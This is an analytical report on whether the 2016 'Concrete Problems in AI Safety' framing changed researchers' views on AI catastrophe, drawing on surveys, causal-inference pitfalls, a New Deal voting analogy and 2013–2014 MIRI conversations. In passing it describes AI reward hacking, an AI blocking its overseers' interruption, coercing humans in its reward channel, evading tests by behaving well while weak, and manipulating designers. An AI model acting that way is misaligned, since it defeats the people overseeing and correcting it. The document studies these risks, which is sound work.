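# Did the engineering framing of AI safety change researchers' minds? Telling conversion from earlier concern about catastrophe

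## The engineering framing and the claim that it changed minds

Machine learning safety is the field of research that tries to stop machine learning systems from causing unintended harm. These systems learn their behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer, so they can fail in ways their designers did not foresee. The failures studied range from a speech recogniser that mistranscribes an accent with full confidence to the possibility of a system far more capable than people that no one can switch off. A researcher can spend a whole career on the first kind of failure without considering the second.

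Catastrophic concern is the belief that advanced AI carries a non-negligible risk of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale, and that this risk deserves work now. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at five per cent but thinks nobody can usefully work on it for decades does not have catastrophic concern by this definition.

The best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) summarises the argument of that period in three steps. First, progress in AI will jump to a single, generally capable system that pursues goals and can dominate the rest of the world. Second, almost any goal would lead such a system to disaster, because resources and freedom from interference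 help with almost any goal. So building one without great care ends in catastrophe. Bostrom's example is a system whose only task is to make paperclips. Without any malice, it turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and blocks its overseers, since an interruption would mean fewer paperclips. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) locates the danger in deploying, perhaps irreversibly, an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives.

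### Why many researchers were unmoved

Between 2014 and 2016, many people who built AI systems thought concern about AI catastrophe was premature at best. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, put it in a line that stuck: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported it from a conference that March. Ng based his view on the state of the technology, writing in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that AI was still very limited. In an earlier interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from current work to the outcome people feared. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) included a more conceptual objection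 from Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, that the popular dystopia equates intelligence with autonomy, though a machine might have one without the other.

These prominent voices may not have been representative. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) provides better evidence of what ordinary researchers thought, because it included an open question about the misunderstandings behind public worry. Of the 74 machine learning researchers who described one, thirteen said that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the present rate, ten that they overestimate the state of the art, and nine that they underestimate the distance to open-ended tasks. Eleven objected to the idea of AI controlling humans or being in conflict with them, and seven blamed fiction. Grace (2017), who helped run the survey, read the answers about distance as basically one view.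 Grace also suspected that, because researchers often take it for granted that nobody should worry about a danger decades away, they mistakenly assume that anyone who is worried expects the danger soon.

In the same survey, many researchers accepted that advanced AI could end in catastrophe but did not think the problem deserved work now. Asked to suppose that machines one day outperformed human workers at every task, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. But when asked how valuable it was to work now on the problem of badly specified goals, compared with other problems in the field, 22 per cent answered "much less valuable" and 41 per cent "less valuable", according to Slate Star Codex. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian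 non-profit that works on the dangers of very advanced AI, excerpts a White House report of October 2016 that took a similar line. The report allowed some attention to harmful superintelligence but held that it should not be the main driver of public policy.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They presented safety as the prevention of accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world ...". Such accidents don't require a superhuman machine. They can happen because designers specified the wrong objective function (the formula whose value the system learns to maximise), took too little care over the learning process, or made some other implementation mistake.

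The running example is a robot that cleans an office. The five problems are five ways in which it could go wrong.

- Negative side effects: the robot does its job but damages something that the objective function left out, such as a vase standing in its path.
- Reward hacking: the robot scores well by a trick that defeats the purpose, for instance by disabling its own vision so that it finds no mess.
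- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every action, so the robot has to learn from occasional judgements that a stray phone probably belongs to someone and a sweet wrapper does not.
- Safe exploration: a robot that learns by trying things out may experiment with mopping strategies, but must never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: methods that worked in the training environment, such as harsh cleaning fluids on a factory floor, do harm in an office, and the robot applies them with no sign of doubt.

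The paper's treatment of problems such as side effects makes it an engineering paper. One obvious remedy for side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, by subtracting from its reward some measure of the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the room, *s*ᵢ, and the initial state, *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot with that penalty would also resist changes that other people make. A better version compares the future under the robot's actual behaviour with the future in which it does nothing, so that only its own influence counts. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box is not passive. The discussion ends with an experiment a graduate student could set up. A simulated agent has to move a block through a room full of vases, in a new random layout each time, and the experimenter observes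 whether it learns to avoid breaking the vases without an explicit instruction.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the word "superintelligent" only twice outside its reference list. The introduction says that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios, that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can lead to imprecise speculation. Near the end, the related-work section describes Bostrom and others as a "futurist community" and contrasts their philosophical approach with the paper's empirical one, which it expects to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. The paper never mentions human extinction, and it uses "catastrophic" to refer to a robot helicopter hitting the ground or an agent mismanaging a power grid. The conclusion calls small accidents "a very concrete threat" and larger ones harder to gauge.

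"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still contains the logic of the older argument. Bostrom's paperclip factory and the paper's broken vase both result from an objective that specifies only the task. The section on reward hacking notes that a system whose reward passes through a human being has an incentive to coerce or harm that person, and that a sufficiently capable agent might see through a trap laid to catch it misbehaving. The paper also names growing autonomy as a trend that makes all these problems worse. Readers who knew *Superintelligence* would recognise its argument on a smaller scale, while others would find a list of open problems in reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

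The public announcements had a similar emphasis. Olah's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), written for Google, described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" and the five problems as minor issues today that would matter for future systems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), published a day earlier, acknowledged that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, and ended with the hope that the problems would inspire more people to do it.

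*Concrete Problems* is the model case of what may be called the engineering framing, which presents AI safety as the prevention of faults in present or near-future machine learning systems, without relying on arguments about human extinction or superintelligence. This definition makes no assumption about authors' motives. The framing is also strategic when authors choose it for its effect on an audience and their own reasons are wider than those they give. Some of the paper's authors had written about longer-term risks before 2016, so it is fair to ask whether its framing was strategic.

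### The claim, and who has a stake in it

OpenAI hoped more people would work in the field. This report tests the stronger claim that researchers who entered through engineering examples such as the vase and the wet mop later acquired catastrophic concern because they had entered that way. This is somewhat plausible. A student might take up reward hacking as a technical puzzle, find that each remedy fails against a more capable agent, and begin to wonder what happens when the agent is very capable. Many researchers in 2016 already granted some probability of disaster and doubted only that the work was worth doing. A list of feasible experiments could remove that doubt, and so complete their catastrophic concern, without changing their estimate of the danger.

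*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Only 21 per cent of all those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the second step in Bostrom's argument. The link between concern and familiarity fits the claim that the engineering framing changed minds but doesn't establish it, since people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn the concepts.

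Whether the framing changes minds matters to funders. If it does, a grant for ordinary work on robustness also gains future allies on the larger risk. If it only gives an occupation to people who were already worried, the grant pays for their labour, which may still be well worth having. A critic who suspects concealment would say that people with a wider agenda published a narrow one and waited for recruits to absorb the rest. *Concrete Problems* cites Bostrom openly and explains why it sets his scenarios aside, which is evidence against outright concealment. Whether the recruits changed their minds is a separate question, and both the critic and the hopeful funder assume that they did.

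Others count how many researchers hold each view. Etzioni asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, found that 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that Russell had chosen that answer, and that in Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15 per cent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had earlier answered the sceptics' list of names with a longer list of eminent researchers who took the risk seriously. Grace observed in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017) that such lists mean little unless one knows how many names there are to draw from.

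They also mean different things depending on whether the people on them became alarmed before or after studying the technical problems. If a hundred researchers began as sceptics and became alarmed through that study, it would be roughly as if the argument had been checked a hundred times. If they were already alarmed and chose the field for that reason, their number is mostly a result of who applied.

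### Five kinds of entrant

An entrant is a researcher who starts publishing in machine learning safety or takes a post or grant in the field. Five invented examples show how much entrants can differ in their concern about catastrophe.

Anna reads *Superintelligence* as a student in 2014 and is persuaded, but she has no idea what to do about it until *Concrete Problems* shows her something she can publish. She had prior concern, meaning that she worried about catastrophe before she encountered the framing or entered the field. The framing's effect on her was mobilisation, meaning that it brought her into the field without changing her belief.

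Ben, a robotics student, thinks talk of extinction is science fiction. He studies reward hacking because it looks like a good thesis topic, but after three years of failed attempts to fix it, he is afraid of a catastrophe. Ben has converted, meaning that he now has a concern about catastrophe that he lacked before. The engineering framing caused his conversion if he would not have changed his mind without it.

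Chloe starts out as sceptical as Ben and works on distributional shift in medical images. In 2020 she tries GPT-3, a language model that could write essays, summarise texts and add numbers without separate training for each task, and she revises her view of how far off general AI is. She is also a convert, but the engineering framing did not change her mind, since she would have revised her view in any other branch of machine learning.

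David is a hypothetical professor who has worried about AI catastrophe since 2012 but has kept it from his colleagues. He starts working on safe exploration because a student proposes the topic. Years later, when the subject is more respectable, he states his concern publicly, so he is disclosing an old view rather than changing his mind. Real people were in David's position. Slate Star Codex quotes Russell's remark that senior figures who had never shown any concern in public were telling him privately that the field must take the issue very seriously.

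Elif works on safe exploration because warehouse robots break things. She was never concerned about catastrophe, and is not now.

Suppose all five publish their first safety papers in 2017, each citing *Concrete Problems* in the opening paragraph, and an outsider looks them up in 2022.

| Entrant | Actual view in early 2016 | What changed afterwards | What an outsider finds in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
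| Anna | Concerned | Her research topic | Safety paper, then a public warning |
| Ben | Not concerned | His belief, because of the framing | Safety paper, then a public warning |
| Chloe | Not concerned | Her belief, because of GPT-3 | Safety paper, then a public warning |
| David | Concerned, in private | What he says openly | Safety paper, then a public warning |
| Elif | Not concerned | Her research topic | Safety paper, no warning |

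Anna, Ben, Chloe and David have left the same record, and each looks like a convert. Elif's record differs only because the other four spoke up; had Anna kept quiet, her record would be indistinguishable from Elif's. The content of the papers would not help much either. Burden and colleagues observe that the simulated test environments researchers built for such problems bear on the risks from superintelligent systems and are also useful for self-driving cars. Asking the entrants also has limits, since Anna, Ben and Chloe can all truthfully say that *Concrete Problems* brought them into the field.

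To distinguish Anna and David from Ben, the outsider would need a baseline record of each person's view before they encountered the framing. A baseline cannot distinguish Ben from Chloe, because both were sceptics in 2016. For that, the outsider would need a comparison group of similar researchers who never encountered the framing, to estimate how many of them came to worry anyway.

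## What it would take to show that the framing caused a change of view

Without the engineering framing, Ben would have stayed a sceptic, whereas Chloe would have come to fear a catastrophe anyway. The same comparison applies to a group of researchers who were not concerned about catastrophe when they met the framing. Let *p*₁ be the share of them who became concerned afterwards, and *p*₀ the share who would have become concerned over the same years without the framing. The effect of the framing on belief is *p*₁ − *p*₀. An investigator could get *p*₁ from good records, but would have to estimate *p*₀ from other people, because everyone in the group met the framing and so nobody can observe what they would have believed without it.

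This difference is a net figure, because the framing may also reassure some readers. A student who would have been alarmed by *Superintelligence* might read about vases and wet mops first and conclude that safety is routine engineering. If the framing converted ten people and reassured five who would otherwise have become worried, the difference would be five.

The phrase "without it" also needs a definition, because a student who never sees *Concrete Problems* might read nothing about safety or might read Bostrom instead. To find out whether the framing changed any minds, we would compare reading the paper with reading nothing. A funder choosing between engineering and philosophical agendas needs the comparison with Bostrom, which could give a quite different answer.

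### Belief, entry and speech

The framing could affect what researchers believe, whether they enter the field, and whether they say openly what they think. Each effect has to be judged separately against what would have happened without the framing. Without it, Anna would have been just as worried but would have worked on something else. David's belief dates from 2012, so the framing did not change it, but it may be the reason he eventually spoke if engineering papers made the subject respectable.

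Researchers may also hide their concern. A junior researcher who joins a group that describes its work as accident prevention may decide that talk of extinction would embarrass her colleagues. If she becomes worried but keeps quiet, she is counted as unconcerned. Researchers can also change their minds without entering the field. A computer vision researcher might read *Concrete Problems*, start to worry about catastrophe, and go back to computer vision, and no list of safety researchers would include this convert. A questionnaire that asked only for the probability of disaster would miss other converts, who already accepted the risk but came to think, because of the framing, that it deserves work now.

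### A worked example

Suppose that 100 researchers meet the framing and then enter machine learning safety, and that five years later 60 of them are concerned about catastrophe. If 40 of those 60 were already concerned beforehand, a funder could credit the framing with at most the 20 new cases. Those 20 come from the 60 entrants who began unconcerned, so *p*₁ is one third.

Now suppose that in a comparison group of similar, initially unconcerned researchers who never encountered the framing, a quarter also became concerned over the same five years. At that rate, 15 of the 60 unconcerned entrants would have changed their minds without the framing, so it accounts for the other 5 changes.

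Now suppose the records miss 10 of the 40 people with prior concern, because those 10 never wrote it down or said it in public. An investigator would count them as unconcerned at the start and concerned at the end, so they would look like converts.

| | Complete records | Ten prior concerns unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently unconcerned at the start | 60 | 70 |
| Of these, concerned after five years | 20 | 30 |
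| Share who appear to have changed | 33% | 43% |
| Changes expected anyway, at one in four | 15 | 17.5 |
| Changes credited to the framing | 5 | 12.5 |

The estimate has more than doubled, even though no more people have changed their minds. Each unrecorded case adds one apparent conversion but only a quarter of a conversion to the number expected without the framing, so it inflates the estimate by three quarters of a person. In general, *m* unrecorded cases inflate it by *m*(1 − *p*₀). The error is largest when *p*₀ is small, meaning few people change their minds without the framing, which is also when a true effect would be easiest to see.

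The example is generous in its assumptions. It assumes that all 100 entrants encountered the framing, can still be surveyed after five years, and answer truthfully. It also assumes that the comparison researchers resemble the unconcerned entrants in everything else that affects belief, that they have not picked up the framing second-hand, and that the quarter estimated from them is exact.

Errors in the comparison group could offset the errors among the entrants. Suppose the comparison group also had 40 people with prior concern and 60 without, and that 10 of the 40 left no record of it. It would show 25 apparent changes among 70 people, 5 fewer than the entrants' 30, and the estimate would again be 5. But researchers who stay out of safety probably include fewer people who already worry about catastrophe, and so fewer whose earlier concern went unrecorded. If only 40 out of 400 had prior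 concern, and 10 of those left no record, the estimate would fall from 12.5 to about 11, still more than twice the true figure of 5.

Chance also matters with numbers this small. If each of the 60 unconcerned entrants had a one-in-four probability of changing their minds without the framing, there would be roughly a one-in-ten probability that 20 or more did so.

### Selection and common causes

Researchers choose their field, and the traits that lead them to it may also affect what they later believe. Ben chose reward hacking over image compression, perhaps because he enjoys thinking about how systems go wrong or has more patience for speculative questions. Either trait could make him more likely to become worried whatever he worked on. If a third of people with his temperament would have become worried anyway, the framing had no effect on the 60 in the example, and we couldn't see this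 from the comparison group because its members had a different temperament. An investigator can reduce this selection problem by matching people on subfield, career stage and university, but there are few records of traits such as patience for speculation.

Events other than the framing can also change many minds at once. GPT-3 changed Chloe's mind, and later language models gave everyone in machine learning reasons to reconsider how far off general AI was. An investigator who recorded entrants' views in 2017 and again in 2022, with no comparison group, would credit the framing with any change of view these models caused.

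A comparison group rules out a common cause only if that cause affects both groups equally. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) uses the term "environmental confounding" for the tendency of people with social ties to share surroundings that affect them all. Safety researchers at a company that builds large language models may see a new model months before a medical imaging group does, and see more of its failures. If they then become more worried than the imaging group, their access to the model could fully explain the difference.

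If Ben took his job at such a company because of *Concrete Problems*, then the framing did cause his change of view by the counterfactual definition, since without it he would not have been there to see the model. But it did so by leading him to the job, not through the argument about side effects and reward hacking. He should therefore be included in a count of how many converts the framing produced, but not used as evidence that studying the technical problems is itself alarming.

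### Influence among colleagues

Researchers also persuade one another. If Ben shares an office with Anna and gradually comes to share her worry, it is hard to establish that she persuaded him. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) explains why. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties with each other. In the paper's example, a boy named Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him. Or the two may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, which came from the same taste for thrills that makes them jump. Or the bridge may be collapsing, in which case jumping is sensible.

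Anna's earlier worry is evidence about her temperament. Because people partly choose their colleagues by temperament, it is also evidence about Ben's temperament, which helps to predict what he will believe later. Her past view therefore predicts his future view even if the two have never discussed the subject. Shalizi and Thomas show that adding a record of Ben's own earlier view does not remove this problem. With that record we can establish that his view changed, but not that Anna caused the change.

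One proposed way around this uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, so a stronger statistical link from Joey to Ian would seem to be evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas tested the idea on a simulated network of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. People with a similar hidden trait were more likely to become acquainted, they tended to name friends near the middle of the trait's range, and the trait alone drove their behaviour over time. In about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, the link was still stronger in the direction that the test treats as a sign of influence. The analogous test in AI safety, which would check whether students come to resemble their supervisors more than the reverse, could fail in the same way.

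Another simulation is relevant to comparisons between subfields. Each simulated person had a fixed trait that shaped whom they knew, made an initial choice by coin flip, and then mostly copied their neighbours. The trait had no effect on the choice, yet the two were clearly associated within a few hundred steps, and in one run the association later reversed. Suppose a survey finds reinforcement learning researchers more worried about catastrophe than computer vision researchers. *Concrete Problems* is addressed mostly to reinforcement learning researchers and would be a natural explanation, but the gap could also have arisen because each group talks mainly to itself and opinion drifted differently in each.

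The remedies are demanding. An investigator can measure the hidden trait, or at least the part that shapes either people's ties or their beliefs. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an online service on 46 characteristics, and note that an unmeasured one could still account for some of the apparent influence. They also suggest calculating the largest association that homophily alone could produce, since any excess would have to come from influence, but they leave this to future research.

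Influence can also hide a real effect of the framing. If Ben, once converted, persuades friends in the comparison group, more of them will change their minds than would have without the framing. The investigator will then overestimate *p*₀ and underestimate the framing's effect.

### People missing from the count

It is easier to list safety researchers than everyone who read *Concrete Problems*. Suppose that 1,000 researchers who are unconcerned about catastrophe read it. Sixty enter the field, and 20 of them later become concerned, while 10 of the other 940 also become concerned. A study of the entrants would find that a third had changed their minds, but only 3 per cent of all the readers did, including any who would have done so without reading it.

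Restricting a study to entrants can even make unrelated traits look connected. Suppose that 100 people in a field of 1,000 are worried about catastrophe, and that half the worried and half the unworried enjoy engineering puzzles. All of the worried enter safety, along with 50 of the unworried who enjoy puzzles. Half of the entrants who enjoy puzzles are then worried, compared with all of those who don't, since worry was their only reason to enter. An investigator who saw only the entrants might conclude that enjoying engineering puzzles keeps people from worrying, although the two are unrelated in the field as a whole.

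The baseline has to record a person's views before they encountered the framing, which may be years before their first safety paper. Some readers may become worried about catastrophe because of the framing, then enter the field because of that worry. If the investigator records their views on the day they take a safety post, these converts will count as having had prior concern, and the effect of the framing will look too small.

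Departures can also raise the share of researchers who are concerned without changing anyone's mind. Suppose again that 40 of 100 entrants are concerned and that nobody changes their view. If half of the 60 unconcerned entrants leave for better-paid product work and everyone else stays, the concerned share rises from 40 per cent to 57 per cent (40 of the remaining 70). Departures could also hide conversions, for instance if people who become very worried give up technical research for policy work. A study can avoid these errors by following named individuals, including those who leave, instead of comparing the field's average opinion in two different years.

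### The same dispute about New Deal voters

Political scientists have tried to separate conversion from mobilisation in a much larger population. The Democratic share of the American presidential vote rose from 28.8 per cent in 1924 to 60.8 per cent in 1936, after the Great Depression and the first years of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The increase came from former Republicans who changed sides, people who had not voted before, or both. Political scientists count anyone new to voting as mobilised, including young people with no earlier loyalty, so a new voter is only a loose match for Anna, who already had a settled view.

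Kristi Andersen's *The Creation of a Democratic Majority* (1979) attributed over 60 per cent of the change to mobilisation, relying mainly on surveys from 1952 to 1972 in which people recalled the party they used to favour. This was weak evidence, because people forget many of their own changes of party. *Reconstructing Past Partisanship* (Niemi, Katz and Newman, 1979) found this by checking people's memories against their earlier interviews. The loyalties recalled in the surveys Andersen used also implied that Democrats had led by nearly two to one among young voters in 1924, a year of Republican dominance.

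Erikson and Tedin (1981), in *The 1928–1936 Partisan Realignment*, used polls taken at the time, the straw polls of the magazine *Literary Digest* and the first Gallup surveys, to compare first-time voters with people who had voted before. New voters were 15 points more Democratic than established ones in 1928, 3 points more in 1932 and 1 point less in 1936. They made up roughly 30, 20 and 20 per cent of the three electorates, so their extra support contributed 4.5 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 4.9 points of the total Democratic gain of 27.7 points. By this calculation, mobilisation accounts for 18 per cent of the gain and conversion for the other 82 per cent.

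Campbell (1985), in *Sources of the New Deal Realignment*, used the same polls and reached nearly the opposite result. One of his objections was to how Erikson and Tedin decided which voters were established. Campbell (1986), in *Voter Mobilization and the New Deal Realignment*, illustrates it with an imaginary Irish immigrant, Patrick Murphy, who ignores politics until 1928, when the Democrats nominate a Catholic, and votes Democratic from then on. Erikson and Tedin count Patrick as new in 1928 but as established in 1932 and 1936. Campbell estimates that nearly 40 per cent of the voters they counted as established in 1936 had, like Patrick, first voted in 1928 or later. Counting such voters as established makes it look as if established voters converted, though Patrick never did. The ten entrants with unrecorded concern produce the same error in the worked example.

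Campbell therefore separated people who had first voted in 1928 or later from those who had voted before. He estimated the size of each group from voting totals and death rates, and adjusted the polls to match the actual results. His baseline was the average Democratic vote from 1904 to 1924, 37.5 per cent. Over the three elections of the realignment, the older voters averaged 48.8 per cent Democratic and the newer ones 57.5. Each group made up half of the 1936 electorate, so the newer voters, who were 20 points above the baseline, contributed 10 points to the Democratic gain, and the older ones, who were 11.3 points above it, contributed about 5.7. Mobilisation of newer voters thus accounted for 64 per cent of the gain and conversion of older ones for 36 per cent. When he varied his assumptions, the share for mobilisation stayed between 58 and 67 per cent.

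Much of the disagreement, however, comes from the choice of counterfactual. In Campbell's own figures for 1936, older voters were 56.4 per cent Democratic and the whole electorate 60.8, which was 23.3 points above his baseline. If none of the newer voters had turned up, the Democrats would have lost 4.4 points, or 19 per cent of their gain, which is almost exactly Erikson and Tedin's figure, even with Patrick in the right group. Campbell asks instead what would have happened if the newer voters had voted as the electorate did before 1928, and finds that they account for 59 per cent of the gain. He regards the first comparison as a mistake, because it would show no mobilisation at all if new and old voters ended up equally Democratic. But his own comparison measures a departure from earlier voting, and a 21-year-old in 1936 had no earlier vote to depart from. Anyone who claims that a given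 share of concerned safety researchers are converts faces the same choice, and should say which counterfactual they are using.

Deaths among voters also made conversions harder to measure. Andersen had argued that the older voters who died during these years were disproportionately Republican, so their deaths could be mistaken for conversions. Campbell thought the reverse was possible, because people who began voting before the Republican gains of 1896 may have been less Republican than those who followed. He had no data to settle the question, so he assumed that deaths affected both parties equally. Polls also missed some voters. The *Literary Digest* wrongly predicted a Republican victory in 1936 because, according to *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, most of Roosevelt's supporters did not send back their ballots.

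*The New Deal Realignment in Real Time*, a later study by Norpoth, Sidman and Suong, followed opinion for longer, using nearly 200 polls from 1937 to 1952 with close to half a million respondents. The first poll, from March 1937, shows a Democratic lead in party loyalty about as large as the one in 1952, which fits Erikson and Tedin's account of a realignment that was complete by 1937. But by 1940 the Republicans had almost caught up, and the lasting Democratic lead appeared only in 1948. Most of the Democrats' gains among older voters had faded. A single follow-up after five years, as in the worked example, might not distinguish temporary alarm from a settled change of view.

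Sorting voters into converts and newcomers also doesn't explain why the converts moved. Norpoth (2018), in *The American Voter in 1932*, examined a confidential survey for the Republican campaign and found that most voters did not mainly blame the government for the Depression, the obvious explanation, and that Prohibition mattered more to them. Kantor, Fishback and Wallis (2013), in *Did the New Deal Solidify the 1932 Democratic Realignment?*, isolated one possible cause, federal relief and public works spending, which varied from county to county. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in spending caused by factors that should have no other connection with voting. They estimated that raising a county's spending from nothing to the average of $277 a head would have added 10 percentage points to long-run Democratic support. *Concrete Problems* offers no such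 variation, because it went online for everyone on the same day.

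## What the authors of the engineering agendas believed beforehand

Hardly anyone recorded what readers of *Concrete Problems* thought about catastrophe before the paper appeared. There is better evidence for some of its six authors, because they had been arguing about the subject since at least 2013 with people who were already alarmed and who kept notes. The notes cover Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt much more fully than the others.

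### October 2013: an argument about smiling faces

On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student there, met Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director. Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting. He explained that he kept having conversations with Amodei and Steinhardt in which they marvelled at MIRI's bad strategy. MIRI described the three visitors as members of the effective altruism community, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

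*A conversation about MIRI strategy*, an edited transcript from Open Philanthropy, discusses Friendly AI, MIRI's name for a very capable system that keeps pursuing goals good for people even as it rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty of building one with an AI whose real goal is smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so its programmers watch it succeed ten thousand times and assume it will keep producing happiness. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything with smiling faces. The programmers missed this because they had tested the AI only while it was weak.

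Steinhardt and Amodei didn't find this believable. They argued that a system that makes people smile needs a detailed understanding of what pleases them, and that it seemed odd to pair that understanding with so crude a goal. Steinhardt called such an AI "extraordinarily dysfunctional". Yudkowsky replied that the AI would know the difference between happiness and a smile, but that the programmers would have misunderstood it because they had seen only its behaviour. MIRI's list of disagreements, published with the transcript, includes Steinhardt and Amodei's view that this whole class of failures was implausible.

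Yet the smiling faces example has the same structure as reward hacking in *Concrete Problems*, where the cleaning robot disables its own vision. Perhaps the two men had changed their minds by 2016, or they may have held both views all along, since it is easier to believe that a limited robot will cheat on its objective than that a system will behave well through every test and then destroy the world.

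Amodei and Steinhardt accepted more of Yudkowsky's argument than their reaction to the example suggests. Amodei granted that an AI devoted to making paperclips was logically possible, and thought the whole field would agree if it were put that way. But he doubted that such a system would get far, because an AI with a badly flawed picture of the world would probably break down before it could do much damage. He thought being safe and working at all might therefore go together. Yudkowsky answered that a system has to work to be safe, but that working isn't enough. Steinhardt conceded that giving an AI the right goals was a real problem, but expected people to have plenty of incentive to solve it before anyone built a superhuman machine. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt knew of no one. Later in the meeting, Steinhardt urged MIRI to take up a version of the problem that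 he thought was clearly worth working on: how could an AI with unlimited computing power learn what a person wants if nobody can write it down?

Amodei was more reserved. When Yudkowsky complained that academics did no good work on Friendly AI, Amodei pointed out that they were still debating whether it deserved to be a separate field. But he also spent a good part of the meeting proposing safeguards. One was to have an AI print each step of a plan with its expected result, and to limit how many rounds of feedback it received before its designers altered it, so that it had fewer chances to manipulate them. So in October 2013 Amodei took the danger seriously enough to design against it. It is unclear whether he thought it deserved work now, which is the second half of catastrophic concern.

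MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript for clarity, brevity and privacy, so no conclusion should rest on a single phrase. The list of disagreements is stronger evidence because Steinhardt wrote the first version, Yudkowsky supplied his own replies, and MIRI published it only once all the participants were happy with it.

The group also discussed how to recruit researchers. Yudkowsky believed that MIRI had to solve at least half of a problem before anyone outside would take it up. Amodei disagreed, saying that academics were clever enough to do the rest if MIRI explained in plain English what the problem was and why people should care about it. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to convince machine learning researchers that the danger was real and persuade them to work on it. Nobody suggested recruiting researchers without mentioning the danger. *Concrete Problems* later explained its problems in plain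 English, as Amodei had asked, but the reasons it gave for caring about them were mostly about ordinary accidents.

### January 2014: "poorly engineered systems"

Steinhardt talked to Muehlhauser alone on 21 January 2014, three months after the meeting, and MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased summary. Muehlhauser thought that researchers ignored the long-term problem because they had never followed the arguments. He would meet AI scientists who put human-level AI 300 years away and, when he asked, learn that they had read nothing on the question. Steinhardt thought the larger obstacle was that MIRI's culture and writing style were foreign to academics. He said that to motivate AI safety, he would point to "bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems", add that people increasingly relied on autonomous systems, and conclude that someone had to work out how to avoid unacceptable software errors.

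This is the engineering framing, almost two and a half years before *Concrete Problems*. Steinhardt's phrase is close to the definition of accidents in that paper, which he co-wrote with Amodei and others. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since any engineer might describe accidents this way, but at least one of the six authors had already considered the framing as a way to reach an audience.

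Muehlhauser had already tried the engineering framing in a draft essay called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He considered the approach worthwhile, but some people disliked it because they expected it to lead researchers into work of almost no value. He had a related worry from MIRI's workshops, where participants who treated MIRI's questions as logic puzzles could spend all day on something that looked close to Friendly AI and contribute nothing to it. The people who had contributed most kept asking how an AI would use the result. Muehlhauser said that even with a better framing, he would still have the problem of getting people to care about Friendly AI. He expected the framing to bring in people like Elif, who works on safe exploration without ever worrying about catastrophe, but he did not count on it to change their beliefs.

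Steinhardt was more hopeful. He thought MIRI could get people to care about long-term AI safety without convincing them of its controversial claims, and gave himself as an example. One of the first things he had seen on MIRI's website was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. He disagreed with it and with other MIRI views, but still called the problem "really important". In October, Amodei had been fairly sure that Steinhardt accepted the possibility of a paperclip maximiser, which is much the same idea as the orthogonality thesis. Either Steinhardt's view was subtler than the summary, or one of the two paraphrases is wrong. Steinhardt considered it equally reasonable to expect a good outcome or a bad one, and didn't think anyone needed to be confident of a bad one to justify working on the problem.

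He thought a clearly identified next difficulty that they could start on would attract researchers more than a general appeal to long-term importance. He advised MIRI to replace its abstract picture of a future superintelligence with a sliding scale of problems, from those of today's systems to those of systems a few decades later. He recognized that this plan had a weakness, because the work that solves the easy problems might be entirely different from the work that solves the hard ones. Muehlhauser thought this would be common. Engineers can test a self-driving car, turn it off, adjust it and test it again, but they may not get a second try with an AI that improves itself.

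Muehlhauser said most researchers would find the engineering story more compelling than an attempt to convince them of self-improving superintelligence. Steinhardt said this was the change of framing he recommended.

### 2015: what Amodei and Steinhardt told a funder

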